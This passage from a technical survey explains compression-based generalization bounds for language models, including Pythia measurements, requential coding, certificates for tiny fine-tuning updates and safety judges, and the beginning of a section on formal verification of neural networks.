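Finzi and colleagues give an example with V = 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 1/20 of a parameter per token, so C is 3 × 0.693/20, or 0.104 nats per token. They put the total gap at about 1.8 nats, of which C ln V contributes 1.12, smoothing 0.46 and loss variation roughly 0.2. Azuma's inequality would give a gap of about 3.0 nats in the same case, even with the best fixed amount of smoothing. With the 1.8-nat gap, a model with a training loss of 2 nats has a certified upper bound of about 3.8, which is clearly non-vacuous because uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

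### The Pythia measurements

To see how the terms change with model size, Finzi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout the models' training, so they could pick one near 20 tokens per parameter for each size. They quantized the models to 4 bits per parameter with GPTQ, an algorithm that compensates for each rounding error by adjusting the weights not yet rounded. Quantization failed for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they dropped it.

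The loss variation S fell with model size along the fitted curve

S = 0.27 + 8337 · N^(−0.54).

The constant is plausible because text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. The quantization gap also fell, meaning that larger models lost less from rounding to 4 bits. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), did not fall, because they depend only on the bits per parameter and N/D.

| Parameters | C ln V | Smoothing cost | Loss variation term | Total before quantization gap |
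|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 2.31 |
| 1 billion | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 2.17 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
| No limit on size | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.13 |

*Nats per token at 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter with V = 50,000, calculated from the theorem and the fitted curve. Totals may differ from the sum of the terms because of rounding.*

A hundredfold increase in size reduces this total by only 0.17 nats, and further growth could reduce it by almost nothing more. At a fixed bitrate, the proved gap approaches about 2.1 nats instead of zero. A gap of that size multiplies perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, by about eight.

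The title *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* is therefore only partly justified. The theorem gives each quantized model a valid certificate, and both the guaranteed loss and the penalty improve over the tested range, whereas larger models got worse certificates in the fixed-data results. But the proof covers each model separately. The improvement with scale is a measured trend in two of the smaller terms, and no theorem shows that it must continue. Losing the 12-billion-parameter model also weakens the evidence for the trend at the largest scale, where it matters most. The failure may have more to do with GPTQ than with the model, but quantizability is one of the two things that were supposed to improve.

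A falling upper bound also doesn't show that the true gap is falling. A model that sees most of its text only once usually has nearly the same loss on new text as on its training text, so a penalty of more than 2 nats is mostly slack. The held-out bound from 10,000 fresh documents has a margin of about 0.2 nats and also covers new contexts.

Training on more tokens per parameter would tighten the bound far more than scaling the model and data at a constant ratio. At Qwen2.5-72B's 248 tokens per parameter, still with 4 bits per parameter and V = 50,000, the sum of C ln V and √(2C) falls from 2.03 nats to 0.27. This assumes that 4 bits are still enough, which is less certain when the model is trained on more data per parameter.

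### The prequential estimate of what a model has learned

The certified gap vanishes under compute-optimal training only if the code grows more slowly than N. Finzi and colleagues argue that the information in a model grows more slowly than N. They estimate this information with prequential coding, which uses the model to compress the training data during training.

The sender and the receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes the next batch of text with the model's current predictions, which takes as many nats as the model's loss on that batch. Both sides then train on the batch, so their models stay identical. By the end, the receiver has the training data and the trained model, and the message length is the area under the loss curve.

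Most of this message describes the data. To isolate the model's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of nats needed to encode the same data with the final model. The difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is zero if the model learns nothing, because the curve is flat, and small if the model quickly learns a simple pattern. It is large only if the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training.

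They find that this estimate grows roughly as √N along the compute-optimal path. The number of weights grows as N, so each weight would hold less information in a larger model. This would explain why rounding the weights does less harm in larger models. An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues is consistent with this. As they quantized GPT-2 models more coarsely, the models lost memorized random sequences much sooner than sequences generated by a rule.

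The sublinear growth follows from the usual shape of loss curves. If the loss approaches its limit as D^(−β), the area above the final loss grows as D^(1−β), which is slower than D for any positive β. An exponent of one half requires β = 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit had β = 0.28, which would give N^0.72, so the claim that growth is sublinear is more secure than the exact rate.

If the √N scaling is right, C falls as 1/√N. For a model 100 times larger, C ln V would then be 10 times smaller and the terms in √C about 3 times smaller. The certified gap would tend to zero as N grows.

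But the prequential estimate is a heuristic and can't support a guarantee. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that both message lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible ones, and the difference between two upper limits is not an upper limit. Suppose the joint message for the data and the model takes 100 units, and encoding the data with the final model takes 90. The estimate for the model is then 10. But if a shorter code could describe the data in 80 units given the model, the model might need 20. The subtraction also doesn't produce a code of the estimated length from which a receiver could rebuild the model.

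The full prequential message is a valid code for the model, but it includes all the randomness in the training text. With an average loss of at least 2 nats per token, C would be at least 2 and C ln V would exceed 21 nats, making the bound vacuous at any scale.

Even if we accept the estimate, it would improve the certificates only for models larger than any Finzi and colleagues tested. They extrapolate that it falls below the length of the quantized code at a model size that the paper's text gives as about 20 billion parameters and a figure caption gives as 30 billion. Qiu and colleagues later replaced the estimate with a valid code, which gives the extrapolation to a vanishing gap better support.

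## Bounds from coding the training process

A code for a trained model can describe the training data instead of the weights and leave the receiver to repeat the training. Prequential coding, which Finzi and colleagues used for their estimate, works this way. The sender transmits no weights, so N does not appear in the message length.

### Why prequential codes are long

Qiu and colleagues split the expected length of a prequential message into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which is the number of bits needed even when the true distribution is known. The second is the extra bits needed because the model is imperfect, which equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, summed over all the batches.

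For text, the data's own entropy makes up most of the message. With 20 tokens per parameter and a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the message takes 58 bits per parameter, but storing each weight uncompressed takes only 32.

The receiver doesn't need most of these bits to get a good model. A different random sample from the same source would train a model that is about as good, but a prequential code has to reproduce the exact sample. At every step, it also uses extra bits in proportion to the full remaining gap between the model and the true distribution, although the model improves only a little in each step.

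### Sending any sample instead of a particular one

Relative entropy coding avoids the bits needed to send one particular sample. Suppose the receiver knows a distribution P, and the sender wants the receiver to have any random draw from another distribution Q. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of samples from P. The sender picks one and transmits its number.

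For example, let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The sender can go down a list of fair tosses, accepting every head and one in three tails. Half of all tosses are accepted heads and a sixth are accepted tails, so three quarters of the accepted tosses are heads, which matches Q.

This saves nothing for a single toss, but it saves bits for a long batch. The KL divergence between Q and P is 0.189 bits per toss, or 189 bits for 1,000 tosses. A particular sequence of 1,000 tosses from Q takes 1,000 bits in a code designed for P. Even a code designed for Q, which the receiver doesn't have, would take 811 bits on average. With relative entropy coding, the sender searches a list of batches of 1,000 fair tosses for one with about 750 heads. Such a batch turns up roughly once in 2¹⁸⁹ tries, so its position in the list takes about 189 bits to write.

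With the best selection rules, the expected message length in bits is at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21,

which is 209 bits for the 1,000 tosses. The logarithm appears because the receiver doesn't know the KL, so the sender has to write the number in a code that works for numbers of any size. If P and Q are the same, the sender can simply accept the first batch. The message then takes only a few bits, however random the data.

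### How requential coding works

Qiu and colleagues apply this trick at every step of training. They encode a model called the student, and a second model, the teacher, guides the choice of the student's training data.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's initial weights, the training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed. The sender also has the teacher, usually a network with the same architecture that trains on real data.
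2. At each step, the current student and the seed determine a numbered list of batches drawn from the student's own distribution.
3. The sender picks one using a rule that makes it a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch from its number, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.
5. The teacher trains on more real data, and the process repeats.

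If Qₜ is the teacher's distribution at step t and Pₜ the student's, the code length is about

KL(Q₁‖P₁) + KL(Q₂‖P₂) + … + KL(Q_T‖P_T).

The logarithms and constants are negligible because each batch contains more than 100,000 tokens. On a graph of loss during training, this sum is roughly the area between the student's curve and the teacher's. The length of the prequential message is the whole area under the curve.

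The message doesn't include the teacher's weights, so the sender can choose any teacher. A good teacher is far enough ahead of the student to improve it but close enough to keep the KL small. To shorten the code, Qiu and colleagues averaged the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student did not have to follow random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's state and trained it on real data until it regained its earlier loss. The new teacher was as good as the old one but usually closer to the student.

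### Code length and model size

Qiu and colleagues first compared codes for models with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens. The datasets were OpenWebText split into single characters, small grayscale images from CIFAR-5M split into pixels, and web text from FineWeb split into ordinary tokens. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. It took less than 4 bits per parameter on all three datasets, and far less on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights.

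The requential code was also well below the prequential estimate of the model's information. Finzi and colleagues had expected their estimate to drop below the length of a 4-bit code only at 20 or 30 billion parameters, but the requential code, which is a valid code, is already shorter at 100 million. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that on other datasets the prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential code, although the two are well correlated. So the estimate seems to have been too high in practice.

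Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and with 14 million to 1 billion on FineWeb. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes on all three datasets, and code length eventually fell well below 1 bit per parameter. Quantization cannot go below 1 bit per parameter without removing weights, since each remaining weight needs at least one bit. Larger models have shorter codes because they learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps and need fewer messages.

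Ensembles showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight models of 77 million parameters each on a single stream of synthetic data and averaged their predictions. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single model, even though the largest had eight times as many parameters.

Some of this advantage comes from computation rather than simplicity, because the receiver has to retrain the model and a larger model performs more computation at every step. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might also get shorter codes if larger models helped encode their training data.

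### Guarantees from the requential code

The code length enters the token-level bound through C, which is the code length in nats divided by the number of real training tokens. Qiu and colleagues compared the result with an idealized 4-bit code for an ordinarily trained model. They assumed that quantization did no harm, which favors the 4-bit code because real quantization loses some accuracy.

With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the requential bound improved as models grew, following the true test loss. On OpenWebText, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character between 1.7 and 247 million parameters. For the largest of these models, the C ln V and √(2C) terms alone give a penalty of about 2.4 nats under the 4-bit code, more than the entire certified loss under the requential code. Earlier fixed-data bounds for language models mostly got worse with size. The improvement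 comes from the requential code, since the theorem is unchanged.

The bounds also improved when the data grew with the model at 20 tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats per character at 247 million parameters. This per-character figure can't be compared directly with the earlier gaps of about 2 nats per token. Over a five-letter word, it adds up to 1.3 nats. The 96-character vocabulary also makes ln V less than half as large as for ordinary tokens.

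A fairer comparison uses the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Qiu and colleagues report a rate near 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. The table uses an assumed loss variation of 0.27, the large-model limit in the Pythia fit.

| Code length per parameter | C ln V | Smoothing cost | Loss variation term | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, lossless | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.13 |
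| 1 bit | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.18 bits | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

*Nats per token at 20 tokens per parameter, calculated from the token-level theorem.*

Going from 4 bits to 1 cuts the gap by two thirds. A gap of 0.69 nats only doubles the perplexity. The last row shows the code length needed to match the 0.2-nat margin from testing on 10,000 fresh documents.

The number of bits per parameter kept falling as models grew. Qiu and colleagues fitted a power law to this decline and concluded that, if it continues, C tends to zero and the certified gap vanishes. The fit used only the five largest models, because the smallest ones did not follow the curve. The largest model in the study has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than many deployed models, so the vanishing gap is still an extrapolation, as it was with the prequential estimate, though it now rests on valid code lengths. If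 the code grew as √N, the rate Finzi and colleagues estimated, getting from 1 bit per parameter to 0.18 would take a model about 30 times larger. The gap also shrinks more slowly as C gets small, because the smoothing term falls only as √C.

### Repeated data and learnable structure

The requential code grows with every training step, so its length can reflect memorization, whereas a code for the final weights stays about the same length however long the model trains. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the penalty for code length rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound began to rise. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. The predicted direction is right, but a rising upper bound doesn't show that the test loss rises, or when.

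The code length also depends on how much learnable structure the data contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the term epiplexity for the amount of structure in a dataset that an observer with limited computing power can learn. Formally, among programs that run within a time limit, it is the length of the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with it. Qiu and colleagues estimated epiplexity from the requential code length of models trained on 5 billion tokens from each of several sources. By this estimate, random strings and simple repeating strings contained almost no learnable structure, images contained much more, and text contained the most. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses estimates from the training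 curve to choose training data.

The ratio of learnable structure to data matters most for certification, because the certified gap can vanish only if the structure that models learn keeps growing more slowly than the number of tokens. This is plausible for text, since later documents repeat much of what earlier ones contain, but nobody has proved it.

### Limits of the requential certificate

The certificate covers only the student, which learns entirely from synthetic text and has a slightly higher loss than the teacher. A developer who starts with an existing model has to train a student to imitate it, and can certify only that student. Quantization bounds similarly cover only the quantized model, but quantizing a finished model takes much less computation than training another one. If the teacher trains alongside the student, computing the code length takes about 2.33 times as much computation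 as ordinary training.

No one has produced the actual message, either. The best practical selection rule needs about 2^KL candidate batches per step. For a model with 100 million parameters, 1 bit of code per parameter and about 3,800 training steps, the KL is roughly 26,000 bits per step, so the sender would have to search about 2^26,000 batches at each step. Splitting each batch into small blocks makes the search faster but the code longer. In the coin example, 20 blocks of 50 tosses need only about 700 candidates each, but the bound on the expected code length rises from 209 bits to 428. Decoding takes only about as long as ordinary training.

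Qiu and colleagues therefore drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives a student with the same probability distribution as the real procedure would. They then estimated the KL at each step from the probabilities that the two models gave to the batch, and used the formula for expected message length. The Occam argument requires the actual length, which varies randomly around its expected value, so they bounded the variance of each message and applied Chebyshev's inequality to the total. For a 100-million-parameter model on FineWeb, they estimate with 99% probability that the actual length exceeds the expected length by less than 1%. The remaining 1% chance raises the certificate's failure probability from 1% to at most 2%.

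This reasoning is sound, because a bound requires only that a short code exists. But the resulting certificate is harder to check. Anyone can verify a quantized model's length from its file size, whereas checking a requential code length requires repeating the training or trusting the developer's records of it.

The code is probably still longer than necessary, because it includes some information that models learn early in training and later forget. Qiu and colleagues also expect better choices of teacher to shorten it substantially.

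### Bounds from prequential regret

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes prequential coding rigorous in another way, by proving that part of the message measures the useful information the model absorbed. That part, in bits, is the prequential code length for the training labels minus the final model's loss on the same number of fresh examples. With random labels it is close to zero, because nothing in them helps with new examples.

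Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final model's loss on the training labels instead, and call the result prequential regret. This is a better candidate for a guarantee because memorization increases it. If a network memorizes random labels, the regret is at least about as large as the information in those labels.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on the distribution that the training algorithm would produce with the same inputs and redrawn labels. The proof requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as much probability as their conditional probability given the final weights. The authors acknowledge that they cannot check this condition directly. It is demanding for deterministic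 training with full-precision weights, because if each set of labels leads to different weights, the weights identify the labels with certainty, and the condition holds only if the training loss is exactly zero.

Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on the errors in a fixed test set. They imagine pooling m training and n test examples and splitting them at random. Their code for the weights depends on which examples ended up in the training set, so the message must also identify the split. The proof divides the failure probability by the number of possible splits, (m+n choose m).

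That step makes the bound vacuous, because the bound then always permits 100% test error, even if the regret is zero. If a classifier gets every training example right and every test example wrong, a random split puts all the right answers in the training set and all the wrong ones in the test set with probability 1/(m+n choose m). The bound rules out only outcomes less likely than δ/2 times that probability, and the regret term lowers this threshold further. The bound also permits 100% test error when the classifier makes some training errors, as does the version of the theorem for randomized training. A code for the weights that didn't depend on the split would avoid this problem, but the regret term would still be large, because the proof multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 40 when δ = 0.05.

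The regret is more successful as a predictor. Across 540 image networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, its correlation with the generalization gap was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights. Across 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the correlation was also above 0.9. Part of this agreement follows from how the regret is computed. Yang and colleagues split the training data into up to 40 blocks and encoded each block with a network trained only on the earlier ones, so the prequential code length sums the losses on examples the network had not yet seen. Subtracting the final training loss from this sum comes close to measuring the generalization gap directly.

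## Guarantees for fine-tuned models

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the pretrained model was fixed independently of those examples, the sender and receiver in the Occam bound can both hold a copy of it, so it adds no bits to the message. The sender only has to encode the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A larger base model therefore doesn't increase the penalty unless this change takes more bits to encode.

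### Updates that do not grow with the base model

The code for an ordinary LoRA update, or adapter, grows with the model's width and number of layers, because LoRA trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix of width h, and together they contain 2hr numbers, where r is the adapter's rank. Lamb and colleagues compressed LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 4, but these still took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. All their LoRA bounds were vacuous, even with 300,567 training examples.

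Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed the dependence on width with a method called TinyLoRA. They leave each weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and find its r strongest directions by singular value decomposition, which gives three matrices U, Σ and V. The new weights are

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where the Pᵢ are fixed random r × r matrices. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, and the receiver can recompute everything else from the base model and a random seed. Several matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

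Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, after fine-tuning that trained only 13 parameters of 16 bits each. That update takes 208 bits, so with 7,500 training problems the Occam penalty is about 10 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper gives the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another.

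Such small updates worked well only with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. They suggest that imitation makes the model store irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. The base model may also already be able to do the mathematics and need only a change of style, such as longer solutions.

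### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived certificates from updates of this kind in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first had to deal with randomness in the answers, because a language model samples each token and can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time.

The Gumbel-max trick separates this randomness from the model. At each step, one draws a random number from a fixed distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update, and the noise does not depend on the update. For n training prompts, k sampled answers per prompt and an update of c bits, the Occam argument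 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √((c ln 2 + 2 ln c + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The trick is convenient but probably not essential. Any fixed update has a definite average accuracy on each prompt, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to those averages. Fresh answers are then needed only to estimate the averages.

The bound covers any update with a short code, regardless of how the developer found it. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a large adapter to search for an update, then certified a small adapter.

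1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64.
2. They trained a student from the same base model with TinyLoRA, using 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices. The student wrote answers, and the teacher's probabilities for each token provided the training signal.
3. They rounded the student's 3,984 numbers to five levels and gave the more common levels shorter codes.

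The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 4 billion parameters. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Training the small adapter by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15 points on average.

| Domain | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Certified gap | Held-out margin for as many prompts |
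|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 | 0.18 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 | 0.17 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 | 0.18 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 | 0.08 |

*Gaps and margins in percentage points at δ = 0.05, calculated from the formulas of Zhu and colleagues and from Hoeffding's inequality. The certified gap is the student's measured accuracy minus its certified accuracy.*

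The certified accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the bounds prove that fine-tuning taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. The 51-point gain is for Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries), where the base model got only about 5% right under a strict output format. Part of that gain may come from learning the format.

### What a held-out test would have given

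The margins in these certificates are 6 to 11 points. A held-out test would have had a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 points with as many fresh prompts as there were training prompts, and 1.9 points with only 4,096. Zhu and colleagues estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts. The allowance for sampling error in that estimate is 2.2 points, which is more than the entire margin of a held-out test of the same size.

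Holding out those prompts would have had almost no effect on training. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so a final student and its teacher used at most 25,600 prompts between them, under 6% of the smallest dataset. Most of the prompts counted in n therefore played no part in training the certified model. If the mathematics dataset had contained only 25,600 prompts, the same code length would have given a gap of about 39 points.

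### Bounds for safety judges

The method is more useful when labels are scarce, as they often are for safety judges, which are models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Their version of TinyLoRA trains one to four numbers per layer and uses a single scale factor to decode all of them. With one 2-bit number per layer in a 32-layer model, the numbers take 64 bits, and a separate scale factor for each layer would add 512. Sharing one scale factor cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

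| Judge | Egida (792 examples) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 36.7% (16.8%) | 25.8% (15.8%) | 18.6% (17.7%) | 17.4% (16.8%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 36.1% (17.3%) | 29.8% (14.9%) | 22.7% (13.9%) | 17.4% (16.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36.0% (15.8%) | 26.5% (14.3%) | 17.8% (15.1%) | 16.9% (16.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.5% (20.4%) | 30.5% (20.2%) | 32.2% (28.2%) | 22.6% (21.3%) |
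| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.2% (14.3%) | 25.9% (13.4%) | 23.5% (17.6%) | 20.0% (18.2%) |

*Certified error at δ = 0.05, with test error in brackets, from Lamb and colleagues.*

On BeaverTails, the certified error is within two percentage points of the test error. On Egida, the gap is about 20 points, but the bound is still informative because it rules out an error above 40% using 792 examples, all of which were also used for training.

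The short codes reduce accuracy somewhat. On BeaverTails, the judges with tiny updates had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those with ordinary LoRA adapters. Choosing the judge with the tightest certificate can also mean missing a more accurate one. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the version with the tightest certificate had a test error of 20.4%, while the version chosen by performance on a 10% validation split had a test error of 16.8%.

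However, compression can also improve a fine-tuned model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions for other questions, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the update raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the original model's. Much of the damage was in the update's strongest directions, and shrinking the update accounted for a large part of the recovery.

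A model can also be adapted by changing its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a good instruction for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A language model supplied the prior, so natural-sounding instructions had short codes. The winning instruction, "Is this hate speech?", takes about 25 bits. With 160 examples, the certified error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, barely better than guessing between two labels, while the test error was 11.2%. Solving the kl form of the bound for the same figures lowers the certified error to about 37%.

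### Do larger base models need shorter updates?

If larger base models needed shorter updates, their certificates would tighten with scale even on a fixed dataset. The best evidence that they do comes from Morris and colleagues, who found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their peak performance. They suggest that a handful of parameters might be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks. Their detailed results cover only two model sizes.

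| Base model | 13–16 trained parameters | 49–63 | 196–252 | 392–504 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29% | 47% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | – | 29% | 70% |

*Share of the gain from full fine-tuning that the small update achieved, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Calculated from the results of Morris and colleagues.*

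The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model needs fewer trained parameters than the 3-billion one. But the math-specialized model of the same 7-billion size recovered only 29% of its gain with 196 trained parameters, while the Instruct model recovered 87%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Pretraining therefore seems to matter at least as much as size, though all these results are for mathematics.

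The other experiments do not settle the question. David and colleagues measured how far they could compress LoRA updates while keeping 90% of the gain, on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The achievable compression depended on the combination of dataset and base model, and the order of the datasets by compressibility changed from one base model to another. They also report compression in bits per adapter value, and because a larger model's adapter has more values, a lower rate would not necessarily mean a shorter code.

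The judge certificates hardly depend on the size of the base model. Between the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, the certified error changed by less than one point on every dataset. For Llama Guard 3, it fell by 1.3 to 8.7 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the test error fell too. The code for these updates grows with the number of layers, which is at most 36 in these models, so a much larger base model would add little to it.

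Zhu and colleagues tried only one other base model, which had 2 billion parameters, with an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 1. Its bound was slightly better than random guessing, but the same kind of adapter on the 4-billion-parameter model gave a vacuous bound. Here the bound loosened with the larger model, the opposite of the earlier trend, as one would expect from adapters that grow with the model.

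No one has certified this kind of reinforcement learning above 4 billion parameters, and the judges have at most 8 billion. Zhu and colleagues note that much larger models might not keep their accuracy with updates this short. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for LoRA updates to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But those bounds count tokens as data points, and Lotfi and colleagues' version of that approach does not cover new contexts. The penalty in the Llama-2 bounds also depends on the adapter's parameter count, which is 8.4 million for the 7-billion-parameter model and grows with width.

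### When the base model has already seen the examples

A bound that counts only the bits needed to encode the update is valid only if the base model is independent of the sample used in the bound. The base model may have learned from the same distribution, as Lamb and colleagues point out, but it must not have learned from the same examples. Suppose it memorized the answers to all the training prompts during pretraining. An update of a few bits, or none, would then give perfect training accuracy. Because the code length leaves out the information about the sample stored in the base model, the formula would certify almost perfect accuracy on new prompts, even though the model might get them wrong.

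Some models have probably been trained on problems from popular benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% of all the problems. Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both models completed none.

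Those results are for an older Qwen model and a different dataset, so they do not show that Zhu and colleagues' certificates are invalid. But the prompts used for those certificates come from public datasets that predate the base model's release in February 2026, including well-known benchmarks such as MMLU. The paper reports no check for overlap with the pretraining data. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their datasets were part of the judges' training data, which is weaker evidence than a check would be.

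Held-out testing has the same weakness, because setting aside part of a public dataset doesn't help if the base model was pretrained on all of it. Either kind of bound needs examples that the base model cannot have seen, such as private data or problems written after its release. Once a developer has a few thousand of these, with answers that a program can check, the held-out bound is the simpler and tighter of the two.

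New examples are also necessary if the model will face a different kind of prompt from those in training. Zhu and colleagues test the finished student on labelled prompts from the new domain, which gives an ordinary held-out bound. In nine of the twelve transfers between their four domains, the certified accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. In the worst transfer, from Text-to-SQL to mathematics, it was 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy.

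## Formal verification over a set of inputs

Formal verification proves region guarantees, which rule out failure on every input in a stated set. A specification consists of that input set and a property the output must have. For an image classifier, the set usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a radius ε, and the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value change by at most one step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

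A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output lacks the property. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false specification, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. An incomplete verifier can stop without a verdict.

### Exact solving and its worst case

In a ReLU network, only the hidden units are nonlinear. Once we fix which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network is a linear function, and an efficient algorithm can check whether the property ever fails. But k hidden units have up to 2^k on/off patterns.

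Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state with a variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. A general-purpose solver searches for an input that meets all the constraints and breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical search with arithmetic. They fix the states of some units, check whether any input could produce them, and record each contradiction so they never try the same combination again.

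Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with network size. One way to see the difficulty is to encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

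1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up the clauses shows whether all of them are true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the ends of the range from 0 to 1, so it can exclude inputs in between. The specification "no allowed input makes every clause true" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution, and a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

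This result concerns the worst case. In the yearly verification competition, four tools solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Intervals and their growth with width

The constraints above need limits l and u on each unit's input. Tight limits also settle many units in advance, because a unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no case distinction. Bound propagation finds these limits layer by layer, and its simplest form keeps one interval per unit. Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, and

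a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = a − b.

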